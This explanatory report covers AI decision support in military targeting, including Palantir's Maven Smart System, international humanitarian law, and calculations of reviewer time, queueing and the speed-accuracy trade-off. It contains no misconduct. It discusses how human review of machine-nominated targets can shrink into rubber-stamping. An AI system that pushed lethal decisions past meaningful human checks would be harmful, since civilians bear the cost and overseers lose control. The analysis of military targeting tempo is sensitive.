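# Human-machine teaming in military targeting: decision speed, human capacity and accuracy

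## Military targeting and the machines now used in it

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide whom or what to attack, choose a weapon, carry out the attack and assess the results. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. They review drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and written reports, and propose targets for others to approve.

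Over the past ten years, armed forces have handed a growing part of targeting to software. This arrangement is usually called human-machine teaming, meaning that people and software divide a task and depend on each other. Sensors and software can now generate possible targets faster than people can examine them, and some people conclude that machines must make more of the decisions. Judging that conclusion requires some understanding of which decisions targeting involves and what machines already do.

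### The targeting cycle

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle, also called the kill chain, though the details vary slightly between forces. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases. A hypothetical case illustrates them.

Suppose rockets keep landing on a port. In the first phase, commanders set the aim, which is to stop the rocket fire within a month and keep the nearby town's water and power running. In the second, analysts look for what the rocket fire depends on. They notice trucks visiting a warehouse on the edge of town at night, check this against other sources, and propose the building as a target, which is called a nomination. Other staff work out who lives nearby, what a strike would achieve and which weapon would do the least damage to the surroundings.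 The resulting plan is called a course of action, and might specify the aircraft, weapon, route and time of arrival, such as three in the morning. A lawyer advises, and a commander approves or rejects the plan.

The third phase is the mission, in which the crew finds the warehouse, confirms that it still matches the file, and attacks or turns back. In the fourth phase, analysts compare images from before and after the strike. They check whether the building is gone, whether the strike hurt anyone it should not have, and whether the rockets have stopped; if they have not, the process starts again.

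In real operations, Blanchard and Bruun note, the phases can overlap or run backwards. They add that force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three. For example, an analyst who mislabels trucks in the first week has already influenced a strike carried out three weeks later.

The warehouse is a case of deliberate targeting. Staff prepared the attack in advance, and the building will still be there tomorrow. If a drone detects a truck with launch rails leaving the warehouse and heading for the trees on the night of the strike, going after the truck is dynamic targeting, in which forces find a target and strike it at short notice. Staff have to answer the same questions as before (what it is, who is near it and what to use against it) while the truck is moving, and they may have only minutes.

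Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature from a group that tracks civilian harm, tells a fictional story of an analyst working under time pressure. A phone enters a disused community centre that an army is watching. Software intercepts a text message and translates part of it as "launching soon", and the analyst cannot check the dialect because the duty translator is away. A scoring system rates the phone's registered owner seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, the threshold for treating him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, runs out of time and confirms the score. The story comes from campaigners and is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how doubt can be lost when each step takes the previous step's output as its input. The commander who signs off never learns that the translation was in doubt.

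### What the law asks of a targeting decision

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three main duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack.

Distinction means attacking only military objectives, combatants, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. When there is doubt about a person's status, the attacker must presume the person is a civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, including verifying the target, choosing a weapon and time of attack that reduce the risk to them, warning them where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

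Distinction depends on whether the warehouse holds rockets now, rather than last month. Proportionality requires weighing the expected harm to the families next door against how much the port would gain from the strike. Precautions might mean using a smaller weapon or watching for another night. All three duties also apply to the truck, but less is feasible because staff can verify much less in four minutes than in four weeks. A shortage of time does not make the truck a lawful target if staff cannot establish that it is one.

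These duties fall on people. In observations on its report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, written by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that humans must make the legal determinations and cannot pass responsibility for them to a computer program. People may use software to inform those judgments. Under the law, they must assess the information available from all sources, and some argue that software helps them process more of it. But the ICRC considers relying on one system's output alone unlikely to be enough.

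There are two kinds of targeting mistake. A false positive is something wrongly identified as a valid target, such as a baker's van taken for a launcher. A miss is a valid target that the person or the software fails to flag. Both can cost lives, since a launcher that nobody notices can keep firing. Decisions made in less time tend to contain more errors, which is known as the speed-accuracy trade-off. The ICRC points to "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing the tempo (the number of decisions required in a given time), as a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties.

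### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to a person. Such systems long predate modern AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using a fixed formula that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. The ICRC explains that a machine-learning system, by contrast, identifies an object as a missile by how closely it matches the things labelled "missile" in the data it was trained on. Such a system can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but it also fails in ways that are hard to foresee, and an enemy who changes habits or sets out to deceive can quickly make the training data obsolete.

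Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these systems by what they do. Some describe the situation, for instance by putting every known truck movement on one map. Others predict, for instance, where a launcher will go next, and others prescribe actions, such as which building to strike or which aircraft to use. Many do more than one of these. The ICRC urges particular caution with prediction and prescription in decisions to use force. This seems right, because a recommendation gives analysts a conclusion they would have to draw for themselves from a map of truck movements.

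An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Decision support can be used in any phase of the targeting cycle, but an autonomous weapon operates in the third, applying general target descriptions that people set beforehand.

Blanchard and Bruun see the practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The safety of decision support therefore depends heavily on whether that person can challenge, correct or reject the output.

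The line between the two is blurred. The same American Patriot air-defence missile system can run in a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, or in an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that what a system counts as can depend more on its configuration, rules of engagement and chain of command than on anything built into it.

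Decision support can also drift towards autonomy without anyone changing a setting. Holland Michel worries, in a concern the ICRC takes up, that one program may combine several analyses that people used to handle separately into a single output. The person receiving it can then only accept or reject a finished plan, which means deciding whether to trust the program. Militaries describe a human as "in the loop" when a person must approve each action, and "on the loop" when a person can interrupt. Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that neither term guarantees much about the quality of that person's involvement. An evaluator learns more by asking what the reviewer (the person who accepts, rejects or corrects a nomination) could know and do in the time available.

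### The Maven Smart System

The standard example of decision support in targeting is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to have software review drone video. US drones in the Middle East had collected more than four million hours of footage by 2019. Google was an early partner but left after its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-integration company, took its place.

The name Maven now refers both to the wider programme, which includes work on models that recognise objects in images, and to the Maven Smart System, the software that users see on their screens. The software draws on those models and many other feeds. The most detailed account of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The account relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents, demonstrations by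 Palantir and the Pentagon, and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

The system first combines data from many sources. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal. The data include drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence, documents and the positions of friendly forces. Analysts used to move between separate systems, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another, but now they have a single map.

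Computer-vision models search the live feeds for objects such as vehicles or ships, and a yellow box appears around each possible target. Blue boxes mark no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. Analysts can confirm or correct the labels.

The next step is to match weapons to targets. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration of the sequence by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. A few mouse clicks turn an object on the screen into a detection and move it into a workflow. The software proposes courses of action, the user picks one, and the order to strike goes out from the same screen. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the matching function is called the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" and proposes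 an aircraft or other platform and a munition for each target. CSIS reports that users can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, which a computer can rank. The interface is also meant to show where civilians are, but the user has to judge whether the expected harm to them is excessive, which is a different kind of judgment.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later and let analysts question the system in ordinary language. One tool, Maven Threads, analyses documents that users upload. Another, Maven Agent Studio, provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build new functions without writing code. Another feature helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson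 that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns across time, and can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that officials put the volume of text at about six million pages a day.

Until 2026 the system's language model was Anthropic's Claude. That year Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges the Pentagon's vendors to remove Claude from their work for it. Anthropic went to court, and when CSIS wrote, it was unclear which company's model would replace Claude. The change matters for testing because earlier results may no longer hold with a different model.

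The number of Maven Smart System users has grown quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put it at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. On 1 October the Marine Corps extended access to its whole organisation, including reserves, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). Not all users choose targets. The system now also serves logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), and Marines file their routine situation reports through it. The total number of users therefore doesn't show how many people review a target flagged by the system before a strike.

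On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System* records that the wider Maven programme already had that status at the NGA, which has caused some confusion. Feinberg wrote that the change would bring rigorous testing standards and clear accountability. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, a former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that the timeline felt aggressive for something that had grown so fast. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it met the deadline.

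Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. After more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to find possible targets and that people had double-checked them. By both accounts, Maven is a decision-support system with a human in the loop.

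Matt Mande and Gregory Allen of CSIS go further, judging that the system can speed up targeting decisions without reducing analytical rigour or the quality of judgment. They infer this from the system's design, chiefly from users' ability to validate the AI's labels. The performance figures they cite cover speed, output and staffing, but they give no error rates with or without the system. Their judgment may well hold for a practised team with time to check the labels. However, the ability to reject a label is a safeguard only if the reviewer has the time to check it and the grounds to reject it.

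## Testing the claim that people cannot keep up

The idea that people are too slow to run a modern war is older than the software now used to support it. Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that war was leaving "human space", Robert Bunker's term for the part of a battlefield that people can see and hear. Radar crews already fired at blips on a screen, and the US Navy's Phalanx gun could find, track and shoot at incoming threats by itself. Adams expected weapons to become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and information systems to give commanders more data than they could handle.

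In that period, the Senate Armed Services Committee wanted a third of American deep-strike aircraft to fly without crews within ten years. That did not come close to happening, but the claim that people cannot keep up persisted. According to Common Dreams (2020), US strategists thought by 2020 that battles which once took days or weeks might take hours or even minutes, and that machines were becoming essential at senior levels of command. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, published by Marine Corps University, discusses "hyperwar", in which human decisions almost disappear from the fighting.

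Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle make a milder version of the claim in a UK government concept note from May 2024. They call human-machine teaming in decisions "inevitable, necessary, and desirable" because the speed and quantity of data outpace people's ability to make informed decisions, but they give no measurement of this gap. They want machines to do the heavy analysis and people to deal with uncertainty. They also expect people to trust machines with more autonomy as the machines prove accurate, which could bring their position closer to the stronger version of the claim.

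The claim has long had sceptics. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, pointed out that analysts in the 1960s were already predicting a much smaller role for human performance in combat. Those predictions were wrong, but that doesn't refute later ones, and there is far more data now.

In its strongest form, the argument is that the number of sensors is growing but the number of analysts is not. Each object a sensor detects may need a decision, and an enemy with similar software will leave less time to make it. Training cannot help much because the human limits are biological. Past some point, keeping a person in every decision means either letting real targets go or approving them without review, and a machine working within limits that people have thought about may be safer than a person who only pretends to check.

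The claim that people cannot keep up conflates three complaints: too much data to look at, too many decisions to make each hour, and too little time to make any one decision. Each needs a different remedy. A unit with too much data needs a way to filter it, and one with too many decisions can add reviewers. Adding reviewers does not help someone who has ten seconds to make a single decision.

### Too much data to look at

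The best-known figure for data overload comes from Maxar, a private company that sells satellite images. Its chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts (85 × 365). The Pentagon's own drones and satellites collect far more. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, says it would take millions of analysts to review everything available.

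*Space Based Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (Wyand, 2022) gives Maxar's imaging capacity as 3.8 million square kilometres a day. If Maxar's hypothetical analyst works 2,000 hours a year, covering that area in 85 years, or 170,000 hours, means looking at about 22 square kilometres an hour. The 85-year figure therefore assumes a fairly careful look at every place the satellites can photograph, whether or not anyone has a reason to be interested in it.

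The staff trying to stop the rocket fire on the port might need to search only about 500 square kilometres around the town, which three analysts could cover in an eight-hour shift at the same pace. If the launchers could be anywhere in a region of 50,000 square kilometres, the same daily search would take about 280 analysts and would be hard to do without software.

Wide searches therefore do overload people, which justifies using software for the first pass. But this isn't evidence that people are too slow to judge what the software finds. If a filter reduces those 50,000 square kilometres to 40 possible launchers, a few analysts can go through them in a morning. However, any launchers the filter misses will go unnoticed unless someone regularly checks a sample of what it discards.

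### The cell of 20 and the staff of 2,000

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The corps helped to develop the Maven Smart System through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers practised finding, approving and firing at targets, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds against practice targets. The account draws on interviews with unnamed people and does not explain how performance was measured.

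Records from 2003 cast doubt on the hundredfold saving. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air campaign, lists 1,966 people in the entire Combined Air Operations Center on 21 March 2003. That is close to Probasco's figure, but those people were running an air war of more than 41,000 sorties in 30 days, including refuelling, airspace control and planning. The cell that handled urgent targets had only 25 people on any given day, according to Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force account from the time.

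Using 20 people instead of 25 is a modest reduction in staff. Comparing 20 with 2,000 would be fair only if the 20 also included everyone outside the Corps's cell who supplied it with intelligence, images and working software, and Probasco doesn't give that count. The real reduction is probably between the two, because the 2003 cell also relied on the rest of the center. Orban describes it working with the other planners before any attack went ahead.

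The 2003 cell also had a lighter load than its reputation might suggest. The Air Force counted 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, a category limited to leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and another 686 against other mobile or important targets. Over the 720 hours of the campaign, that is an average of one mission every 51 minutes. Matching this rate with a cell of 20 is useful, but it doesn't show that the cell could handle hundreds of decisions an hour.

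We also cannot tell from the figures whether the smaller cell made more mistakes. Gains of this kind are hard to measure. Dstl's scientists ran experiments to find out whether AI helped intelligence analysts, but the experiments were less informative than they had hoped, partly because they could rarely know what would have happened if someone had made a different decision.

### A thousand decisions in a day, or in an hour

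According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before the system existed. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, divides 24 hours by 1,000 targets to get about 86 seconds per targeting decision. Its author concludes that existing review processes were not built for that pace and wants governments to redesign them, for instance by having other AI systems challenge each recommendation.

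The division is correct, but 86 seconds is the time between strikes. It is the time available to review each strike only if one person reviews them all. Twenty reviewers working in parallel would have about 29 minutes for each strike (20 × 86.4 seconds).

The US Army has a more demanding goal. Probasco reports that its leaders hope to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 reviewers split the decisions evenly, each has 20 times as long, or 72 seconds per decision. If more than one person must check each decision, the time for each check is 72 seconds divided by the number of people checking it.

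| Arrangement | 1,000 decisions a day | 1,000 decisions an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One person reviews everything | 86 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 20 reviewers, one per case | 29 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 20 reviewers, three per case | 9.6 minutes | 24 seconds |
| 20 analysts, then one commander who approves every case | 86 seconds for the commander | 3.6 seconds for the commander |

The last row matters most because it shows the limit on approval. Twenty analysts can each spend half an hour on a case, but if one commander must approve every case, the commander still has 86 seconds for each. Hiring more analysts would not increase that time, although letting a second commander approve strikes would double it.

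Small differences in what people count also change these numbers a lot. The Army's thousand decisions include targets that reviewers dismiss. If 900 of them were easy dismissals that took 30 seconds each, 20 reviewers would have seven and a half minutes for each of the other 100. Strike totals understate the number of reviews because they leave out rejected nominations. If reviewers rejected half of what they saw, 1,000 strikes would mean 2,000 reviews. And a staff of 20 that covers a full day in two shifts has only ten people on duty, so the 29 minutes become about 14.

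None of this shows how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Staff prepare many targets long before the first strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* (2003) describes how the American military spent months before the invasion compiling dossiers on targets and possible collateral damage. CSIS does not say when staff prepared each Iranian target, but they very likely had a target list before the war began, since it opened with 1,000 strikes in a day.

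The targeting officer of a small Marine task force in Iraq describes this preparation in War on the Rocks' *Targeting the Islamic State*. The task force wanted to hit a former Iraqi army depot that the Islamic State was using for weapons, a site of 45 square kilometres with more than 100 bunkers. It took several months to work out which bunkers were in use. On 31 October 2016, aircraft from seven countries struck the site in one coordinated attack. Dividing 24 hours by the number of strikes that day would give a very short time per decision, but it would leave out the months of work behind them. Over its ten-month deployment, the task force carried out 60 deliberate strikes, about one every five days.

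A strike total can also include decisions that no central staff reviewed. By the Air Force's count, nearly four fifths of the aim points struck in Iraq in 2003 fell under close air support (attacks to help nearby troops) or "killbox" missions, in which aircrew look for targets inside an assigned area. Pilots and soldiers presumably made many of those decisions on the spot, many of them simultaneously.

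A target prepared in advance still needs a check on the day of the strike. Confirming that a warehouse still matches its file could take two minutes or a whole night of watching. An evaluator can't tell from the number of strikes how much review took place, and needs a log of when each reviewer opened and closed each file.

### Why waiting times explode near full load

These averages don't account for nominations arriving at uneven intervals. A rocket attack may produce a dozen in a minute, followed by a quiet half-hour. Engineers study this sort of problem with queueing models, and the contractor SRA has done similar work on targeting. It built a simulation of time-sensitive targeting from the Air Force's written procedures and experience in Afghanistan and Iraq, and used it to compare real operations with exercises.

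A much simpler model is enough to show the main effect. Suppose one reviewer needs a minute for each nomination on average, with some reviews taking longer and others less, and nominations arrive at random. The load is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. In the standard model, where review lengths follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution, a nomination waits on average

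load ÷ (1 − load) × average review time

before anyone looks at it. At 80 percent load that comes to 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four minutes. If every review takes exactly one minute, the waits are half as long.

| Load | Nominations an hour | Average wait, reviews of varying length | Average wait, reviews of exactly one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 95% | 57 | 19 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
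| 99% | 59.4 | 99 minutes | 49.5 minutes |

Between the last two rows, the work grows by only about 4 percent but the wait becomes five times longer, because a reviewer cannot save idle time for later. When several nominations arrive together, a queue forms, and it can shrink only during slack periods. A reviewer at 99 percent load has 36 seconds of slack in an hour. At 100 percent or above, the queue grows for as long as nominations keep coming.

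This is a better argument than the 86 seconds that people are a bottleneck. A small improvement in the software that finds targets can leave a reviewer who seems to be coping far behind. A 19-minute wait may not matter for the warehouse, but the truck with the launch rails will have reached the trees long before anyone opens its file. Real waits may well be longer than those in the model, because nominations that come in bursts wait longer than those that arrive independently.

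But the same mathematics strongly supports sharing the work. Suppose 20 such reviewers take nominations from one queue, and there are 20 times as many nominations. If each reviewer is busy 95 percent of the time, the average wait falls from 19 minutes to about 45 seconds, because one of the 20 is nearly always about to finish. Even at 99 percent, the average wait stays under five minutes.

Sharing works only if any reviewer can take any case. If every file must pass through the only lawyer on duty, or the only analyst who reads the local dialect, the table above applies to that person. An evaluator should therefore measure the load at each step separately. A cell whose staff are busy 70 percent of the time on average may include one person who is busy 99 percent of the time, and that person will limit how fast the whole cell can work.

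### Too few seconds for one decision

Adding reviewers does not help when a single decision must be made within seconds. The limits of the human mind matter in such cases, and psychologists have measured some of them.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Meister also explained the figure to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, by saying that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that picking one of them takes ten yes-or-no questions.

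Other tasks give similar results. A memory champion who memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Choice-reaction experiments, in which people respond as quickly as they can to one of several signals, give about 5 bits a second. At that rate, choosing among eight equally likely signals takes roughly 0.6 seconds. The rates for reading (28 to 45) and recognising objects (30 to 50) are higher. The senses collect around a billion bits a second, and the brain discards nearly all of it. Zheng and Meister stress that people can think about only one thing at a time, so giving an analyst a fourth video feed may add very little to what the analyst takes in.

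Reviewers need time to absorb the evidence on a target. Approving or rejecting a nomination is a single bit at most, and anyone can press a button in under a second, so the figure of 10 bits per second should not be applied directly to the decision. Zheng and Meister cite 160 words a minute as a comfortable speed for following a spoken presentation in English. At that speed, a reviewer with 29 minutes could hear a substantial briefing of about 4,600 words, one with 72 seconds could hear about 190 words, and one with 3.6 seconds could hear fewer than ten. Reading would perhaps double or triple those amounts. In 3.6 seconds, a reviewer with a clear picture can tell a truck from a bus but cannot find out who is inside.

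Experience helps with some of this. Dstl describes how firefighters and surgeons make quick decisions in emergencies by recognising a situation like one they have met before, without listing and weighing the options. An experienced analyst may likewise see at once that a supposed launcher is a crane. The method depends on the new case being like the old ones, which is a risky assumption when the enemy is trying to disguise a launcher.

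The laboratory figures may also overstate how well a tired reviewer would perform. Some come from record holders working in short bursts, whereas an analyst may watch a screen for hours while almost nothing happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and found that they missed more after about half an hour. A review step that works in a 20-minute demonstration could therefore work less well at the end of a night shift.

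In Orban's account, the 2003 cell usually worked in minutes rather than seconds. It might be asked to hit a location within 45 minutes, and it sometimes got support to special forces within two or three. Defending against incoming missiles can leave much less time, which is why the Patriot, for example, has an auto-fire mode.

Even when time is very short, the person's thinking speed may not be the problem. The Marine targeting officer recalls watching a house on the Euphrates where the Islamic State was storing weapons. Just before two aircraft began their final approach, four men appeared for a few seconds on a poor-quality video feed and entered the house. The strike liaison phoned to ask whether they were armed. The officer could not tell, but judged from earlier intelligence that they belonged to the group, and the strike went ahead a few minutes later. The officer still doesn't know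 for certain who the men were.

Thinking faster would not have helped, because the video did not contain the information needed to decide. The officer suggests that a drone with better sensors might have followed the men up from the river and shown one of them hiding a weapon, or all four rolling up fishing nets. A machine deciding from the same few seconds of video would have lacked the same information.

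### Time lost gathering data

A rival explanation for much of the delay in targeting is that analysts spend their time gathering data rather than analyzing it. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in a March 2026 interview quoted by CSIS that before technology like Maven, people spent "like 3 percent" of their time "actually analyzing" the data and the rest gathering it.

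If analysts spend only 3 percent of their time on analysis, software that just collected the data and put it on one screen could give them up to 33 times as long for it. Software that did the analysis instantly would save only that 3 percent. Almost all of the gain would come from collecting and displaying data better, so the overload argument would support doing that more than it would support handing decisions to a machine.

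Cukor was recalling his percentages offhand, not citing a time study, and as Maven's founder he has a reason to describe the old way as hopeless. Still, other accounts are consistent with his. Cameron Stanley of the Pentagon said that before Maven, staff had to work across eight or nine separate systems. The Marine targeting officer spent hours watching drone footage that at least two other people had already watched, then pasted stills from it into PowerPoint. The officer believes the bunker target would have taken weeks instead of months if AI had sorted the footage. None of these people complained that they needed more time to decide.

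Poorly connected information systems don't explain the whole problem, since fixing them would not let one person review 280 analysts' worth of imagery in a day. Some of the work of gathering information by hand may also be more useful than it looks. An analyst who has to phone the translator learns that the translator is unsure, while one who sees the finished translation on a screen may not.

Speeding up data gathering also moves the pressure to other parts of the process. In a hypothetical case, an analyst spends an hour on each file, with 58 minutes for gathering data and two for judging it. New software cuts the gathering to three minutes, so the analyst can finish 12 files an hour, and judgment rises from a thirtieth of the working day to two fifths. Ten such analysts used to send their lawyer ten files an hour, which took 50 minutes to review at five minutes each. Now they send 120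 files an hour, which would take the lawyer ten hours to review.

The lawyer reads as fast as before but now has too many cases, because someone sped up one step of the process and left the next one alone. To the lawyer, this looks like the problem Adams predicted, in which machines produce decisions faster than a person can handle them. The unit could hire nine or ten more lawyers, have the analysts send on only their strongest cases, or cut the legal check to 30 seconds. Shortening the check is the cheapest choice and the easiest to make without anyone formally deciding on it, but only the urgency of the targets could justify it. War on the Rocks also warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

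## Working out how much speed a decision needs

Only urgency can justify cutting a legal check to 30 seconds, and people can estimate urgency before they field a system. They need to know how long the target will be available or the threat will last, what they would lose by waiting, and what harm a wrong strike would do. They also need to know whether waiting for weapons, aircraft or political approval would delay the attack anyway.

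Doctors and flight controllers face a similar problem. Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, define the "expected cost of delayed action" as the value of the best action taken now minus the value of the best action taken later. The measure came out of work on displays for NASA's mission control, and they applied it to deciding which injured people to move to hospital first. They call it urgency when the loss grows with every minute, as it might for a bleeding patient. With a deadline, waiting does almost no harm until a certain moment and a great deal after it, and sometimes nobody knows when that moment will come.

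### A missile, a launcher and a building

An incoming missile limits how long a crew has to decide. The commander of the American destroyer USS Carney said that dealing with an anti-ship ballistic missile fired from Yemen took nine to 20 seconds from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to work out whether the missile was heading for them and within reach of their weapons, and make sure nobody was on deck. The crew cannot spend another five minutes checking, so it has to do most of its thinking before the launch, through training and rules about what counts as a threat.

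Mistakes can do serious harm even when a decision has to be made quickly. Firing at a target that isn't there wastes one of the limited number of interceptors a ship carries. The harm can be much greater, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that no AI was involved and that investigators blamed overwhelmed people aboard.

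A mobile launcher also leaves little time to decide, but the exact amount is unknown. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles and drove off. A launcher could be miles away by the time American radar located it, according to CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, a commentary by two academics.

A building usually stays where it is, so an attacker rarely has to rush a decision for fear that it will move. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) gives outdated intelligence about a site next to a Revolutionary Guard compound as the likely cause.

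Any deadline there came from the plan. American doctrine favours hitting many targets at once because the shock makes it harder for an enemy to adapt. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* recounts that in 1991 aircraft struck more than 50 targets in Iraq within 90 minutes. Striking together is a real reason to hit a building at a set hour, but the attacker chooses the hour and can finish the checks beforehand.

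### A worked example

The launcher is the hard case because waiting risks losing it and hurrying risks hitting the wrong truck. Suppose a launcher has parked among similar trucks and a crew must pick the right one. If the crew chooses at once, it is right 70 percent of the time. Watching for five more minutes raises that to 95 percent, but half of such groups drive off within ten minutes. If the trucks leave, the crew holds fire and scores zero.

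The first step is to calculate how many groups are still there after five minutes. If the number halves every ten minutes, it is multiplied by the same fraction in each five-minute half, and that fraction squared is 0.5. The square root of 0.5 is 0.707, so about 71 percent remain.

Suppose a right strike scores 1 and mistakes carry no penalty. Acting at once scores 0.70 and waiting scores 0.95 × 0.707, or 0.67, so the crew should act at once, though the margin is small. The delay alone would lower the score by 0.21 (29 percent of 0.70), but the better choice of truck recovers 0.18 of that.

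Mistakes do cost something, however. Call the cost of a wrong strike *c*, measured against the gain from a right one:

- acting at once scores 0.70 − 0.30*c*
- waiting scores 0.707 × (0.95 − 0.05*c*), which is 0.672 − 0.035*c*

Acting at once and waiting score the same when 0.028 = 0.265*c*, which makes *c* about 0.11. Waiting is better once the harm from a wrong strike exceeds about a tenth of the benefit from a right one. If the harm equals the benefit, acting at once scores 0.40 and waiting scores 0.64.

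The crew only needs to judge whether the harm from a mistake is above or below a tenth, which is not difficult for a strike that might kill a truck driver's family. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the targets leave, though.

| Half the targets have gone after | Still there after five minutes | Waiting is better once a wrong strike costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% | 2.2 times the gain from a right one |
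| 5 minutes | 50% | 0.8 times |
| 10 minutes | 71% | 0.1 times |
| 30 minutes | 89% | nothing (waiting is always better) |

The top row's apparently strong case for speed depends on how much harm a wrong strike does. If that harm is 2.2 times the benefit of a correct strike, an immediate strike at 70 percent accuracy scores only 0.04, and if the harm is slightly greater, striking immediately does more harm than good. The crew can also decide not to fire. They should fire only if the chance of being right is above *c* ÷ (1 + *c*), where *c* is the ratio of harm to benefit. When *c* is 4, that threshold is 80 percent.

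*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) shows that the confidence needed to act rises as the value of acting falls with delay. Suppose the launcher has already fired most of its rockets, so that destroying it gains only half as much, while hitting the wrong truck is just as bad as before. The crew now needs to be 89 percent sure (4 ÷ 4.5). People who feel short of time may be tempted to lower the threshold instead.

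An evaluator who is told only that checking makes decisions "95 percent accurate" cannot tell whether it helps the crew find the right truck, as in the example, or only shows whether to leave a single truck alone, as is often the case. Suppose there is only one truck, 70 percent of such trucks are launchers, and a five-minute check classifies 95 percent of launchers and 95 percent of bakers' vans correctly. A crew that waits now destroys 0.47 launchers per nomination (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.707) instead of 0.67, because checking cannot find a launcher when the only truck is a van. Waiting becomes better only when the harm from a wrong strike is more than about 0.8 times the benefit of a right one. The harm of killing civilians would probably still exceed that threshold, but by a much smaller margin.

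A good score doesn't make a strike lawful either. If a 30 percent chance of error leaves real doubt about whether the people in the truck are civilians, the law rules out an immediate strike.

### When something else is slower

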